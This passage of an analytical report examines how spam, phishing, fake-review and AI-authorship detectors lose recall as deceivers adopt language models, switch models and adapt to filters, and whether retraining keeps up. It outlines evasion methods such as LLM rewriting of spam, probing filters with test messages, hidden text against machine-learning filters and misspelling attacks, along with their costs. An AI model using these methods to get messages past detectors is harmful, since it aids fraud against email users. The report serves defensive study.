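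Singh's harshest test went at least partly that far. Accuracy was between 31% and 41% for all three models on all three collections. With equal numbers of true and false articles, a detector that flags everything or nothing gets 50%, and a badly placed threshold can't by itself push accuracy lower. Llama 3's 37% on LUN means it flagged true articles at a rate 26 percentage points higher than fakes, so it rated the true article more likely to be fake in at least a quarter of all pairs of one true and one false article. Singh and colleagues do not report errors on true and false articles separately. Separate figures would help show how much of the failure an attacker could cause by rewriting only the fakes.

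## How fast the losses arrive

A fixed detector can lose recall because more deceivers start using language models, or because the models they use become harder for that detector to recognise. Let s be the share of deceptive texts that language models write, and let d be the detector's recall on human-written deception minus its recall on machine-written deception. Compared with a world in which people write everything,

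loss of recall = s × d.

Dated samples of real messages give some idea of s. Tests of the same detector on text from successive models give some idea of how d changes, though nearly all these tests use authorship detectors. No published study appears to have measured both for the same detector.

### Spam took 29 months, and targeted fraud is slower

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimate that by then language models were writing at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise (BEC). ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it took about 29 months for language models to be writing half of spam.

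Nobody can tell for certain who wrote a given email, so Hao and colleagues relied on three authorship detectors. They assumed that people wrote practically all email from before ChatGPT, which meant that any old email a detector flagged was a false alarm. They also checked the detectors against emails that they had generated themselves. If a detector flags a share q of new emails, has a false positive rate f and catches a share r of machine-written emails, then

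s = (q − f)/(r − f).

Suppose a detector flags 2% of the old emails and 32% of the new ones. If it catches every machine-written email, the machine-written share of the new emails is 31%. If it catches only 80% of them, the share is 38%. An estimate that ignores the misses is therefore a minimum, provided that people haven't started to write more like chatbots. If they have, the detector would wrongly flag more human-written emails, and the true share could be lower.

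The gap between spam and BEC makes sense. According to SmarterMSP, a site for IT service providers, BEC depends on precision and typically targets one senior person, such as a finance chief, with a request for a transfer. A fraudster who sends a few carefully chosen messages gains little by automating the writing. But some of the gap may come from how it was measured, since BEC messages are often brief and authorship detectors do worse on short texts.

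#### Only the emails that were caught

Every email in the sample was one that Barracuda had already detected. The study therefore can't show how many malicious emails got through, or whether that number rose. The missing emails also bias the estimate of s if Barracuda's filters catch one kind of email more readily than the other. With recall h on human-written emails and a on machine-written ones, the machine-written share among caught emails is

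s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × h].

If the filters caught 95% of human-written spam and 70% of machine-written spam, a machine-written share of 51% among caught emails would imply a true share of 59%. For BEC, the same rates would raise the share from 14% to 18%. If the two rates were swapped, the true share for spam would be 43%. That is plausible, because the old fake-news detectors that Su and colleagues tested mostly caught a higher proportion of ChatGPT's fakes than of people's.

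### What adoption alone would cost

Assume that a fixed filter has 95% recall on human-written attacks and 70% on machine-written ones. Both figures are assumptions, chosen to match the worked example of decay at the start of the report. The filter's overall recall is then

recall = (1 − s) × 0.95 + s × 0.70.

When s is 0.51, recall falls by almost 13 points over 29 months, to about 82%, an average loss of 0.4 points a month. When s is 0.14, recall is 91.5%. The next table varies the second assumption.

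| | Recall on AI-written attacks: 90% | 70% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 51% AI-written | 92.5% | 82.3% | 67.0% |
| BEC, 14% AI-written | 94.3% | 91.5% | 87.3% |

The left-hand column may be closest to what spammers were doing. Wang quotes Wei Hao as saying that attackers mainly used AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies". The lighter of Afane and colleagues' rewrites was meant to evade detection and lowered Gmail's recall by only five points, so proofreading alone might lower it less.

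Adoption alone can't push this filter's recall below 70%, the level it reaches when language models write every attack. Recall falls further only if the machine-written attacks become harder to catch.

False alarms can grow the same way when honest writers adopt the models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites estimates that language models had modified up to 22% of the content in computer science papers by September 2024. Suppose 22% of honest email is also AI-assisted, and a filter wrongly flags 10% of that email and 1% of other honest email. Its false positive rate would be about 3%, three times the rate before honest senders used AI.

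### Trustpilot in the week after a release

Reviews offer rare evidence of how deceivers might respond to particular models. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 for *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*. They compared the seven days before with the seven days after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Those windows contained about 2.8 million reviews.

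Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues reasoned that fakes would mostly be unverified, and so used the verified reviews as a control group. Their estimate, with adjustments for company and calendar week, is

(unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before).

Comparing unverified with verified reviews cancels out events that affect both equally, such as holidays. After OpenAI's model releases and price cuts, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings. The proportion of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and that of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. Model releases accounted for more of the shift than price cuts did, and the effect was strongest for companies with the most and the fewest reviews. Short bursts of reviews also followed releases.

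Lerman and colleagues suspect that companies were using the new models to attack competitors. If so, some deceivers switch models within a week, far faster than spammers as a group took up AI. But their study design doesn't show which reviews were machine-written or fake, and angry customers with genuine complaints may also use new chatbots to write reviews. Lerman and colleagues expected AI to make reviews more alike, but they found no significant change in similarity or length. One of the ten dates marks only a discount on a model for live conversation, an unlikely tool for writing fake reviews.

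The design also can't show how much of Trustpilot's content is machine-written. It measures only the change around each date, so it would miss a company that had used the same model all year. The data exclude the reviews that Trustpilot removed, and its filters may catch promotional fakes more easily than hostile ones.

Trustpilot says that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake and that this share has stayed roughly stable from year to year. The stable share isn't evidence that its detection has held up, because Trustpilot would remove 6% of reviews if 8% were fake and it caught three-quarters of them, or if 12% were fake and it caught half.

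### Detectors followed from one model to the next

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests authorship detectors on successive versions of the same models. Detectors that need training are fixed after learning from the earliest version in each family, then tested on later ones. The benchmark covers updates, fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) and pruning (removing parts of a model), but only over a short period. Its GPT-4 versions run from June 2023 to April 2024 and its dated GPT-4o versions from May to November 2024, according to the list in *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on a newer detector. All of these versions are older than GPT-5.

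Nakajima and Mizuno's test covers a longer period, using 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers had the models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The researchers trained neural networks to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each network's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

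Detectors trained on a given version caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites, but their results on other versions varied widely. In the table, the gap runs from the newest version in the training data to the version tested.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Gap in months | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions | 26 or more | at most 0.6% |
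| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3 | 7 | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 | 23 | 86% |
| All earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 4 | 26.6% |
| All earlier Meta versions | Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 99.2% |
| All earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 16 | 3.8% |

The first three rows show fixed detectors. The others show detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno had retrained up to the previous release. For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor from the same company, these retrained detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They failed badly on the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer (Meta's newest model in the test).

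Even with a higher false positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught only 58% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14% of Muse-Glimmer's. A much simpler detector based on word frequencies also failed on these two models, as did detectors tested on rewrites from two other prompts.

#### Distance matters more than age

A detector trained on one model version can fail on older versions as well as newer ones, so these failures don't show that newer models write more like people. Among pairs of versions from the same company, a detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer one's rewrites in 47 of 104 cases, and a detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older one's in 41. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

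Differences in vocabulary predict these failures better. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the versions' word frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. The larger the divergence between two versions, the less well a detector trained on one worked on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). The correlation was still −0.79 after adjusting for the time between releases. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

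Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use, had trouble with a different set of models. Nakajima and Mizuno sent it 400 rewrites from each of the 23 versions. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It raised one false alarm in 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram's developers may have trained it on GPT-5's text, which would explain the low miss rate for that model. Across all the versions, its miss rate had no significant relationship with release date.

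#### A similar break in essays

Jiangang Hao (2026), who is not the Hao of the email study, reports a similar break in essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*. For each of seven OpenAI models, Hao generated 400 essays on two questions and trained a detector on 300 of them and 100 human essays. The detectors used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a reference model, here GPT-2.

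Detectors trained on essays from any one of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini worked well on essays from the other four, with an AUROC always above 0.8 and often above 0.9. These five models were released over almost two years. Detectors trained on o4-mini also worked on GPT-5's essays, and vice versa, but detectors trained on either group did poorly on essays from the other. OpenAI released o4-mini less than three months after o3-mini. A new threshold would not have fixed the poor transfer, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks essays.

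OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as o4-mini, but in the abstracts test, detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models still caught more than 85% of GPT-4.1's rewrites. The tests of the two models used different texts and detectors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that detection accuracy can drop sharply for one model and not for another of the same age.

#### General models hold up better

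A language model that judges texts without special training is also a fixed detector, as long as its developer doesn't update it. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, then judge all of these and 1,000 texts written by people. They sorted the models into three generations. The table gives the average share of machine-written texts that each generation caught, calculated from its miss rates.

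| Detectors from | Texts from 2023 to early 2024 | Texts from 2024–25 | Texts from 2026 | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 60.1% | 60.4% | 51.9% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 92.8% | 93.9% | 86.6% | 3.6% |

The middle generation of detectors scored 8.5 points lower on texts from 2026 than on texts from its own period, a much smaller drop than the collapse at GPT-5. The newest detectors also caught about seven points fewer of the 2026 texts than of the 2024–25 texts, even though they were the same age as the 2026 texts. Most of the middle generation's loss may therefore have come from the 2026 texts being harder for all capable detectors, rather than from its detectors being out of date. The oldest models had almost no detection ability to begin with, so they could lose very little.

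### When newer text looks easier to detect

One analysis, taken at face value, suggests instead that newer models were easier to detect. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors to find the machine-written passages in texts that people and models had written together. They plotted each detector's F1 for each generator against the generator's release date. F1 rose by 0.109 a year for one detector and by 0.045 for the other, though the second trend wasn't statistically significant.

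Tolstykh and colleagues reject that reading. The oldest generators in the test, such as the first Llama and the Russian model ruGPT, were small open models rare in the training data, while newer commercial models such as GPT-4o were common in it. For the detector with the steeper trend, F1 was 0.48 on the smallest models and 0.83 on the large commercial ones, but the first figure is based on only 32 texts and the second on 4,539. Tolstykh and colleagues say a test would have to compare models of similar size and openness to isolate the effect of release date.

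Even that wouldn't measure how a fixed detector decays, because their training data already included recent models. In a separate experiment on whole texts, they removed every model from one developer (DeepSeek, Mistral or Meta's Llama) from the training data. F1 on that developer's texts fell by about one point at most, perhaps because the training data still included other developers' models from the same period. Nakajima and Mizuno likewise found that a detector trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. Detectors may lose less accuracy on models from an unfamiliar developer than on models from an unfamiliar generation.

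### From authorship to deception

All of these tests measure how well detectors identify who wrote a text, and the longest one uses honest abstracts. How far the results apply to a deception detector depends on what that detector has learned. Su and colleagues trained a network on true news written by people and fake news written by ChatGPT. It relied so heavily on ChatGPT's style that it missed most fake news written by people. If a new model dropped that style, the network's recall could collapse with a single release.

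A filter that detects demands for a password has no obvious reason to fail just because a new model uses different adjectives. It would lose recall if the new model phrased the demand differently, as some generators did in the phishing benchmark by Chen and colleagues. But that benchmark compared models side by side rather than in order of release. Deception can also change for reasons unrelated to language models, such as the new phishing campaigns behind the small decline in *AURA*.

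### No support for a half-life

None of these sources supports giving detectors a half-life, a fixed period in which they lose half their remaining recall, and the longest test is evidence against one. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector trained on GPT-4 went from catching nearly everything to at most 0.6% in 26 months, which implies a half-life of three and a half months or less. The same calculation gives almost nine years for the detector trained on Qwen2.5, which still caught 86% after 23 months. Recall also didn't fall steadily over those periods. Loth and colleagues' statement that classifiers "degrade rapidly on the next" generation fits GPT-5 well but most of the other releases poorly.

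Counting in releases instead of months doesn't help much. Two of the 20 releases with a predecessor defeated detectors trained on earlier versions. If every release had the same independent chance of doing so, the best estimate of that chance would be 10%, and a detector would have an even chance of surviving about seven releases. But with only 20 releases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the estimate of seven releases could be anywhere from two to 56. The calculation also assumes that someone retrains the detector after each release it survives, so a detector that is never retrained would probably do worse.

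A detector that fails suddenly on a new model in the laboratory also loses accuracy in real use only as fast as deceivers switch to that model. In the earlier example, 51% of spam was machine-written and the filter's overall recall was 82%. Suppose the filter catches only 20% of the spam written with a new model. If a tenth of the spammers who use AI switch to that model, overall recall falls to 80%. If all of them switch, it falls to 57%. The Trustpilot data suggest that some deceivers may switch within a week, but don't show how many. The email data end four months before GPT-5's release, so they can't show how quickly spammers adopted it.

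## Whether attackers adapt to the detector

Spammers adapt to a detector when they change their messages because a filter blocked the last batch. Some instead switch to a new language model because it is cheap or writes better English. That kind of change can make a fixed detector perform worse or, as with most of Su's old fake-news detectors, better. Adaptation lowers recall whenever it works, because an adaptive attacker keeps only the changes that get through.

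### A game between filter and spammer

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that standard methods for handling concept drift let the data change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". They model spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. For each message the filter would catch, the spammer looks for the cheapest change that would get it through, and makes that change only if it costs less than the delivered message is worth.

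Real spammers can't be sure that a change will work, so it helps to write the condition with probabilities. Let p₀ be the chance that the original message gets through, p₁ the chance after rewriting, V the value of a delivered message and C the cost of rewriting. Rewriting pays if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C.

Josten and Weis paid 0.17 cents per email to rewrite spam with GPT-3.5 in one experiment. Assuming that rewriting raises the chance of delivery from 5% to 30%, it is profitable if a delivered message is worth more than 0.17/0.25 = 0.68 cents. For Afane's most heavily rewritten emails, the share that Gmail delivered rose from 1.8% to 19.5%. At the same cost per email, the break-even value would be 0.96 cents. None of these studies measured what a delivered message is worth to a spammer.

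Dalvi and colleagues simulated a contest between a spammer and a spam filter, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A simple word-based filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. When the spammer was allowed about 20 small changes to the wording of each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, which roughly preserves the meaning, the filter missed 408.

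To imitate ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues also ran the filter on a different collection of email, where it did only slightly worse than a filter trained on that collection. The simulated spammer's targeted response, by contrast, made the filter nearly useless. But that spammer had complete knowledge of the filter, which real spammers lack.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to anyone who wants a classifier's approval, including school applicants. In its model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so people alter their input only if they would otherwise be rejected and can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

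A defender who knows the attackers' costs can allow for their response in advance. Suppose lowering a message's score by one point costs k, and an attacker gains V if the message gets past the filter. The attacker can then lower the score by up to V/k points without losing money, so the filter must flag everything above T − V/k to catch messages that originally scored T. Honest messages that score between T − V/k and T become false alarms. If language models cut k to a tenth, this band becomes ten times as wide.

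Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier designed this way on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. But they also proved that for some cost structures, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier, meaning one that no small change would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. Theorists believe they are different.

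### What sets the speed of adaptation

Keeping the filter secret slows attackers down, but Hardt and colleagues warn that details may leak and that outsiders can often learn them from the filter's decisions. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured how many of those decisions an outsider would need to see. Their simulated spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter and observes which ones the filter blocks. The spammer is trying to find a message that passes and stays as close as possible to its ideal sales pitch.

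Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the type of filter and the vocabulary available to the spammer. The median successful message differed from the ideal pitch by 10 to 34 words. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of searches that never got started. But Lowd and Meek designed their search to be easy to analyse, and a spammer who knew something about filters would probably need far fewer test messages.

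The speed of adaptation therefore depends heavily on how quickly attackers get feedback. At one test a second, 9,000 tests take two and a half hours and 261,000 take three days. At one test a minute, 9,000 take six days and 261,000 take six months. A provider that makes test accounts hard to open, or a review site that delays its decisions, could slow attackers down without changing the detector.

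Money is less of an obstacle for large campaigns. At 0.17 cents per test message, the two searches would cost about $15 and $444. If the spammer can reuse the successful text, each further message costs almost nothing to write. Suppose again that delivery rises from 5% to 30%, and that a delivered message is worth one cent. Each message sent then earns an extra 0.25 cents on average, so the $444 search pays for itself after about 177,000 messages. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes an operation that sent up to 2.37 million emails per weekday. A fraudster who writes to a dozen finance chiefs can't spread the cost over as many messages, and gets far less feedback from each attempt.

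The message must also still work on its victims. If rewriting reduces the value of a delivered message by a share w, the condition becomes

[p₁ × (1 − w) − p₀] × V > C.

With the same delivery rates and a cost of 0.17 cents per message, a rewrite that halves the response raises the break-even value from 0.68 to 1.7 cents. A rewrite that loses more than five-sixths of the response would not pay off even if it were free. Neither Afane's nor Josten's rewriting experiment measured w.

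Lowd and Meek end by asking, "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?" If the detector doesn't change, a spammer who finds a way past it could keep using that method for as long as the detector stays in use, and so could anyone who buys or copies the results. Attackers would then have no reason to keep searching, so adaptation would look like a sudden drop in recall followed by little further change.

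When Dalvi and colleagues let both the spammer and the filter keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that had helped spam get through became suspicious in the next round, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then stopped treating them as suspicious, and they became useful to the spammer again.

### A defence that relied on expensive training

An early study of machine-written reviews shows what can happen when a defence depends on C staying high. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent neural network, a forerunner of today's language models, on 617,000 five-star Yelp restaurant reviews and had it write fake ones. Earlier research had put the price of a human-written fake review on Yelp at $1 to $10.

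Yao and colleagues also ran an older deception detector on machine-written reviews without retraining it, a test that is rare in this field. The detector was trained on reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden as suspicious. At the generator setting that was hardest for the detector, it caught 58.4% of the generated reviews, but only 18.5% of its flags were correct. Generated reviews made up 12% of the test, so it must also have flagged about 35% of the real ones. The paper gives no comparable recall for the fakes that Yelp had hidden, so the detector's loss of accuracy cannot be calculated.

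Yao and colleagues proposed an authorship detector as a defence. They trained one network on generated reviews and another on real ones, and flagged a review as generated if the first network predicted its characters better than the second did. The detector reached an F1 of 0.98 when trained on 120,000 generated reviews and 0.80 when trained on 1,000.

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a generator could in principle learn to imitate any pattern a detector relied on, but argued that this would take too much training. Doubling the generator's size from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered the detector's F1 by only 2.7% but increased the generator's training time by 435%.

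That argument assumed that attackers would train their own models and improve them mainly by making them larger. Within a year, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Stay On-Topic*, used a different kind of network, borrowed from machine translation, to write more relevant reviews. People could hardly tell these from real ones, although automatic detection still worked. The method in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) needed only an existing review to start from and a filter for sentiment. When Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022) tested detectors outside the laboratory in *Deepfake Text Detection*, they could collect machine-written text from four online services. Attackers no longer had to train a model themselves. The companies behind the models now pay for the training, and each text costs a fraudster a fraction of a cent.

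The economic part of Yao's argument has therefore failed. Yao's other claim, that generated text carries statistical traces, has held up better. Schäfer's detector supports that claim, although the detector had to be trained on similar reviews.

### Signs of adaptation in real attacks

Most public evidence comes from security companies. In 2025, Barracuda suggested that attackers test different wordings, citing spam emails that look like reworded versions of one another. Spammers could produce such emails without testing them. Attackers who do test may want more clicks rather than fewer blocked emails, and Barracuda mentions both aims.

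Statements from the study's lead author, Wei Hao, don't settle the question either. Hao told Shein that attackers were using AI primarily "to evade spam filters and to reduce grammatical errors and typos", but in the interview with Wang, Hao named only the improvement in quality. Fewer typos may help an email get past a filter even if the sender wasn't thinking about the filter, so researchers can't infer the motive from the email's text.

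Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) provides clearer evidence. It reports more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 that used an old trick to mislead filters. The trick changes what a filter reads but not what the recipient sees, so the sales pitch loses nothing and w is zero. Spammers developed it against keyword filters, and Barracuda now finds them using it against filters built on machine learning and language models. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports a rise in the same practice over more than a year from March 2024. The campaign in The Hacker News also disguised financial words to get them past filters. Senders would have no reason to do this without filters, so it is good evidence that some attackers adapt to filters in general.

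These reports don't show attackers responding quickly to a particular detector, because none of them identifies a change to a filter and then shows attackers reacting to it. Barracuda's million emails are ones it detected, so they can't show how often hiding content succeeds. Hiding content can also give attackers away, since Talos finds it far more often in spam than in legitimate email, but a fixed detector that had never learned this cue couldn't use it.

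Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) comes closest to showing how attackers change their methods over time. Between April and June, the share of QR-code phishing that arrived in PDF attachments fell from 79% to 58%, while the share in Word documents rose to 40%. Microsoft says the two formats have swapped places repeatedly over the past year and attackers appear to rotate between them. This resembles the alternation in Dalvi's repeated game, and it could be a response to filters getting better at catching each format.

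However, some of the changes in format may reflect which suppliers were still in business during those months. In March, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out ready-made phishing tools. Phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, and no replacement emerged on a similar scale.

The takedown also suggests that many phishers depend on a few suppliers for technical skill. If so, the average phisher's ability matters less than the supplier's. A supplier that learned to evade a fixed detector could pass the improvement on to all its customers at once. If a supplier closed, its customers might be unable to adapt.

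### Attackers who have no need to adapt

Hardt's model implies that attackers won't change messages that already get through. In Opara's test, Outlook blocked only 4% of the phishing emails, so perfect evasion could have raised delivery by only four percentage points. At 0.17 cents per rewrite, rewriting would pay only if a delivered message were worth more than four cents. A weak detector may keep its recall for years because attackers have no reason to evade it.

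Fraudsters may also earn more by making messages more persuasive. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails that a model had tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether people or models had written the generic ones. If a message's value is proportional to clicks, evading the detector is a better investment than tripling clicks at the same cost only if it more than triples the chance of delivery, which is possible when 5% of messages already get through but not when 95% do.

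Some attackers send opening emails that give a wording-based detector little evidence of deception. Microsoft reports that generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?" made up 87% to 92% of opening emails in business email compromise in each month of the quarter. Attackers ask for money later, after the victim has replied. Microsoft attributes this to building rapport, not to evading filters, and the stable share gives no sign that attackers felt pressure to change.

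Other attackers are too careless to be studying a filter's decisions. One campaign in June 2026 targeted more than 107,000 people with an attachment whose file name still contained an unfilled placeholder for the date. Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* describes scammers who asked a language model to polish an email and then apparently sent the victim the model's reply along with it. Software can make up for some of this carelessness. Microsoft also describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours and recorded who opened each message. The sender could use those records to choose whom to pursue and to see which wordings had arrived. Microsoft doesn't report that the sender used them to change the text.

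Email providers could use their own records to find out how common adaptation is. A provider would link successive messages from the same campaign, then compare campaigns that scored just above the filter's threshold and were blocked with campaigns that scored just below it and were delivered. The two groups' messages would otherwise be nearly alike, so cheaper models and new trends in fraud should affect both groups equally. If the blocked campaigns' next messages scored six points lower on the same detector, and the delivered campaigns' scored one point lower, adaptation would account for the five-point difference. The time between the block and the drop in scores would show how fast attackers respond.

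Linking the messages would be the hard part, because a blocked sender may return with a new account and domain. The provider would also need to identify phishing that its filter had missed, for example from users' complaints. No provider appears to have published such a comparison.

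## Whether retraining keeps up

A detector's owner can repair it by retraining it on newer texts. How much this helps depends on how often the deception changes and on L, the delay before retraining is finished. The computing may take only hours, but most of the delay comes from finding out that recall has dropped and collecting correctly labelled examples.

### The repair cycle

Before retraining a detector, its owner has to notice that its recall has fallen. The owner can't calculate recall from the detector's own records, because they don't show which unflagged messages were deceptive. If 1% of messages are deceptive and recall has fallen to 70%, the missed deceptions make up 0.3% of all messages. Someone reading unflagged messages at random would need to read about 33,000 to find 100 of them, which would take more than a month at 1,000 messages a day.

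User complaints provide labels faster, but they over-represent scams clumsy enough for someone to notice. Messages the detector has already flagged are the easiest to collect but the least useful, because the detector already catches that kind.

The owner then retrains the detector on old and new examples. The new ones should include honest text written with AI, since Su and colleagues' detectors flagged most of ChatGPT's true stories when their training data included its false stories but not its true ones. Retraining changes the scores, so the owner must reset the threshold using recent honest messages. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, the owner needs about 3,000 honest messages with no false alarms.

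Finally, the owner should test the detector on a generator left out of training, by removing one language model's texts from the training data, training on the rest, testing on the removed texts, and repeating this for each model. The result is a better guide to how the detector will do on the next release than a test on models it was trained on, but it can still be too optimistic. Nakajima and Mizuno's retrained detectors did well on 18 of 20 new releases, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5, one of the two exceptions.

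### Measuring drift message by message

Fernando and Komninos propose a way to detect drift without labelling every new example. Their framework divides a web address's average distance from known phishing addresses by its average distance from known honest ones. It adjusts this ratio for the classifier's confidence, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the average for training addresses that the classifier labelled correctly to get the address's "drift".

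If an address drifts further than expected, the framework records it as abnormal. Once the number of abnormal addresses reaches a limit chosen by the owner, the classifier is due for retraining. If an address drifts so far that it looks more like the opposite class, the framework reverses the classifier's label. The table shows results for a random forest classifier on about 10,000 addresses from each period.

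| Trained on | Tested on | Recall, classifier alone | Recall, with framework | False positives, classifier alone | False positives, with framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 75.2% | 33.4% | 19.8% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 74.1% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 81.4% | 19.7% | 18.2% |

On addresses from 2024, training on data from 2021 instead of 2016 raised recall by 12 points. Adding the framework to the 2016 classifier raised recall by 17 points and almost halved the false positives, so correcting individual labels helped more than training on data five years newer. Using the framework with the 2021 classifier gave the highest recall, but nearly as many false positives as the 2021 classifier alone.

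The 2016 classifier had 86.3% recall on data from its own year. Its recall had fallen 30 points by 2019 and was about the same in 2024, whereas steady ageing would have lowered it further. The addresses came from different repositories, so the change of source may explain some of the loss. The framework also needs its own labelled calibration set to choose its thresholds. Even a false positive rate of 10.3% would mean 103,000 false alarms for every million legitimate addresses.

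Calibration reduced the number of addresses recorded as abnormal by between 42% and 47%. If abnormal addresses arrive at a steady rate, a 47% reduction almost doubles the time before the framework triggers retraining. That doesn't mean the classifier stays accurate for almost twice as long, since an owner could get the same delay by raising the number of abnormal addresses needed to trigger retraining.

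A similar alarm based on wording could fail in two ways. When a language model rewrites a scam to resemble ordinary office email, the scam becomes more like the honest examples, so the alarm may detect little drift even as recall falls. When honest staff start using chatbots, the alarm may detect a large drift in their emails even though the scams haven't changed. Fernando and Komninos tested only web addresses, so their results don't show how often either failure would happen.

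### Generating the next attack in advance

Defenders can generate new training examples themselves instead of waiting for victims to report new scams. *PEEK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper from the ten-detector benchmark, describes a way to do this in a loop. The researchers started with 13,800 real phishing emails. They trained a language model, Llama 3.1, to write similar emails and another network to tell these from the real ones, with each improving against the other. They then used ChatGPT to discard any output that didn't look like phishing. They picked out the most unusual of the remaining emails, grouped them by topic, and put the topics' keywords into the prompts for the next round. They ran the loop twice.

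ChatGPT accepted 84.8% of the trained model's emails, compared with 21.4% from the same model without training. Ordinary fine-tuning came within about four percentage points of 84.8%, so training the two networks against each other added little. Some of the emails covered topics that were rare in the originals, such as a parcel with the wrong delivery address. The most unusual emails relied less on urgency and often used words like "before" and "continue" where older phishing emails used "immediately" and "must".

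Chen and colleagues retrained three phishing detectors on these emails. They also attacked the detectors with DeepWordBug, a program that misspells the words a detector relies on most.

| Detector | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQ | 32% | 90% | 21% | 70% |
| ALBERT | 54% | 88% | 18% | 55% |
| RoBERTa | 54% | 91% | 46% | 77% |

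The three detectors' accuracy under attack ranged from 55% to 77%, though the paper's summary gives it as 70%. The attack still lowered their accuracy by 14 to 33 points after retraining. SQ and RoBERTa lost more points than before retraining, but they started from a much higher accuracy.

The choice of training examples mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on two other collections of generated phishing, it reached only 83% and 58%.

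The improvement is limited evidence that retraining keeps up. If the classes were balanced, the detectors' original scores were close to guessing or worse, so almost any relevant training might have helped. The phishing emails in the test apparently came from the same collections that the generator had learned to imitate, and most of the honest emails came from Enron. A stricter test would use real phishing emails more recent than the training data, or phishing emails written by a generator outside the loop. The attack also covered only one round, whereas real attackers could study the retrained detector and try again.

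### How far a repair transfers

Several studies from 2026 measured how well detectors trained on one set of machine-written texts work on another. These detectors identify machine authorship rather than deception, so the studies don't show how well learned signs of deception carry over.

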